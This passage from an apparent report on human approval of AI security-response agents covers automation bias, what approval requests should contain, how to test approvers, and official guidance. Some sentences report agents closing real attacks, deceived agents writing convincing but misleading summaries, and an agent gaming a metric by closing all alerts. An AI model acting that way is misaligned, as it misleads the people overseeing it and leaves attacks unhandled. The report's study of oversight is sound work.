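The adopters may also have changed in other ways. A SOC that receives a larger budget might buy Copilot and hire more analysts in the same month, and Bono and colleagues acknowledge they can't separate the two effects. They excluded incidents that took more than 12 hours to resolve, which probably include many of the most serious ones.

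The study measured speed and not accuracy, which is a larger problem for judging how well people approve the tool's actions. An analyst who closes a real attack as harmless after two minutes improves the average time. Bono and colleagues list earlier experiments with similar time savings, including a laboratory test on security incidents in which AI help reduced completion time by 23%. In another, on IT administrators, AI help also improved accuracy by about 35%. But automation bias concerns the cases in which the AI is wrong, and average accuracy can improve even if people catch fewer of the AI's errors.

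AI has since taken over some decisions completely. Bugal says that more than half of the cases in Sophos' managed service are now reviewed and closed without a person. Several systems assess each case, and unfamiliar ones may go to a senior analyst. He doesn't say what share of the closed cases turned out to be real attacks. Customers need that number most, given how often the agents in Tsegai and colleagues' test closed real attacks.

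### What an approver needs to see

A request such as "Ransomware on server FS-02, confidence 94%. Isolate?" gives an approver almost no basis for disagreeing. The approver needs to see the evidence behind the verdict, including some that the attacker can't influence, such as the company's schedule of approved changes.

The approval request should name the exact machine and the services that depend on it, since a new analyst may not recognize a name like "FS-02". It should also include how long the action would last, how to reverse it, and an estimate of what the malware could do while the analyst decides. She needs to answer quickly if a server is losing files every second, but if the suspected program hasn't contacted another machine yet, she can take 20 minutes to call its owner.

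The confidence figure helps only if it is calibrated. A bare "94%" from a language model may mean very little, as Canale's measurements showed. The approver could make good use of the tool's track record, such as being right in 46 of the last 50 similar cases.

It also helps the approver to see what the tool didn't check. An agent that searched one hour of logs and found nothing should report that it searched one hour. Otherwise, the approver may take "no suspicious connections" to cover the whole day.

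Summaries make these requests quicker to read. Bono and colleagues present summaries as one of Copilot's main benefits, because analysts previously had to gather each piece of information separately. But an approver who reads only the summary sees only what the model selected as important. If the model misinterpreted the incident, the summary may leave out the evidence that would reveal the mistake. Pasquini and colleagues found that deceived agents can add true details, so a mistaken summary may also look well researched. Defender's link to the underlying records is therefore valuable if the approver has time to use it.

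For the most disruptive actions, a company could ask the approver to record her own judgement before she sees the tool's recommendation. This takes longer, but makes it harder for her to simply copy the recommendation.

### Testing the approvers

A company can test how well its approvers catch mistakes by occasionally adding a wrong proposal to the list, such as isolating a healthy server, and blocking the action if someone approves it. A reliable estimate takes many tests. If an approver catches 15 of 20 planted mistakes, her true rate could be from about 53% to 89%, so the company couldn't be confident that it is above the 55% in the server example.

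Checking a sample of real approvals is less artificial. If 2% of approved actions are wrong, a second analyst needs to check about 150 for a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong action. Ideally, she should not know what the first analyst decided.

Bugal recommends reviewing an autonomous system's decisions especially closely during the first 90–180 days. That should catch common errors, but it could easily miss rare ones. Suppose an agent takes five actions a day and, on average, one in every 1,000 is disastrous. The chance of no disaster in the first 180 days is 41%, and the company might then relax checks it should keep.

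Rehearsals test whether approval works at the times attackers choose. The SOC could send a practice request at 9 pm on a Friday and time the answer. If the on-call analyst takes 40 minutes, that is longer than the average of 29 minutes that CrowdStrike found criminal intruders took to reach a second machine. The company could then pay for faster on-call cover or let the tool take a limited action without approval. The exercise should include reversing an action, because the analyst may find that she doesn't have the role needed to do it.

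Approvers also need to stay good at the work they review. IT-Online quotes Sasha Slankamenac of the technology company Dariel, who argues that AI shouldn't lead to smaller teams. Without experienced people, he says, nobody can really review what the agent is doing. But analysts usually gain that experience by investigating routine alerts, the work companies most want to automate. A company that gives all of it to an agent may have competent reviewers for a few years and then struggle to replace them.

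One remedy is to have analysts investigate a small share of incidents without AI help and compare their conclusions with the agent's. This gives junior staff practice and produces records of independent human decisions, which Microsoft's triage model seems to have lacked.

### The argument for removing approval

Aubley (2026), in *Autonomous AI Defense*, argues that defenders can catch up with fast attackers only by letting AI detect and repair infections "without waiting for human approval at every step". He runs Sevii, a company that sells this kind of software. He also argues that today's AI assistants often add to analysts' work, and that people should set policy and protect critical systems instead of sorting alerts.

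The speed argument is strong for ordinary computers, as the laptop calculation showed. But Aubley also says that attackers get a head start of 241 days on average, and removing approval would do little to shorten it. When an attacker stays for months, it is usually because defenders haven't detected him, so there is no response waiting for approval.

Aubley would also keep some approvals. He describes a system that repairs low-risk machines automatically but needs the SOC's approval before it isolates, restarts or patches a high-value one. Slankamenac would similarly let an agent isolate a single laptop with little or no approval, require approval for some actions that are harder to reverse, and forbid others completely. He warns that requiring approval for every step brings back the delay that automation was supposed to remove.

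Slankamenac also thinks a company's leadership should say which processes can't stop and which can tolerate mistakes, perhaps in 1% or 2% of automatic actions. A company whose tool takes 500 actions a month would then have to reverse five to ten by hand. Approving all 500 in advance, at three minutes each, would take 25 hours. If an employee loses only half an hour to each mistake, the approvals would take far more time than they saved.

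The two men therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest. Valuable machines are a harder case. Both men would keep people involved in decisions about them, but if an infection would do 2,000 units of harm, as in the earlier variation on the server example, waiting half an hour for approval could do much more harm than isolating the server by mistake. Requiring approval for such a server makes sense only if somebody answers within minutes, at any hour. A company that can't arrange this should decide in advance which limited steps the tool may take alone.

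Slankamenac recommends enforcing the company's decision outside the model, so that an agent can't disable an administrator's account until the approval system has recorded an approval.

### What official guidance asks for

NIST (2025) finalised its current incident-response guidance on 3 April 2025. The guidance supports some automatic containment and eviction, and doesn't call for a person to approve every action.

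The main international guidance on AI agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), is stricter. Six cybersecurity agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published it on 1 May 2026. A law firm's note to clients, Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), says it was the five countries' first joint cybersecurity guidance specifically on AI agents.

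According to Cybersecurity Dive, the agencies want a person to approve any action "where the cost of error is high". Their examples include resetting a system and deleting critical records, so wiping a server would need approval. They also tell organisations to put resilience, reversibility and limiting risk ahead of efficiency until security practices and testing methods mature. In its announcement, ASD advises introducing agents gradually and giving them only low-risk tasks.

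It's less clear how the guidance applies to isolating a laptop, because it covers agents of every kind, including ones that pay invoices or answer emails. Waiting for approval does no harm in most of those jobs, but it is risky during a ransomware attack. A rule based only on the harm a wrong action could do will lead to too much waiting.

On 24 July 2026, ASD encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI for cyber defence, starting with well-defined, lower-risk uses before giving agents more independence and access. It recommended human approval for "high-impact or sensitive actions". A company could reasonably read this as allowing a tool to isolate a few ordinary laptops without approval, but not the payroll server.

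In August, ASD recommended having a person review, approve and monitor agents' actions. It also warned that agents may find shortcuts that meet a goal in ways the user didn't intend. For example, a response agent judged by how many alerts stay open could get a perfect score by simply closing them all.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which sets standards for government technology, allows more automation. Under its standard, agencies can have either a human in the loop or a human on the loop, and should make human intervention possible for irreversible or high-risk actions. On-the-loop supervision might meet that requirement for isolating a laptop, but a person can usefully intervene in a disk wipe only before it starts.

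The rules are stricter for industrial systems, where software controls physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. In December 2025, CISA, ASD and other agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which calls for human oversight and ways to keep equipment running safely if the AI fails. It also advises against letting language models make safety decisions. Isolating an infected office laptop stops one person's work, but isolating the computer used to monitor a chemical tank could prevent operators from seeing that the tank is overheating. Approving that action requires knowledge of both the plant and the malware, so a SOC analyst should consult the plant's operators first.
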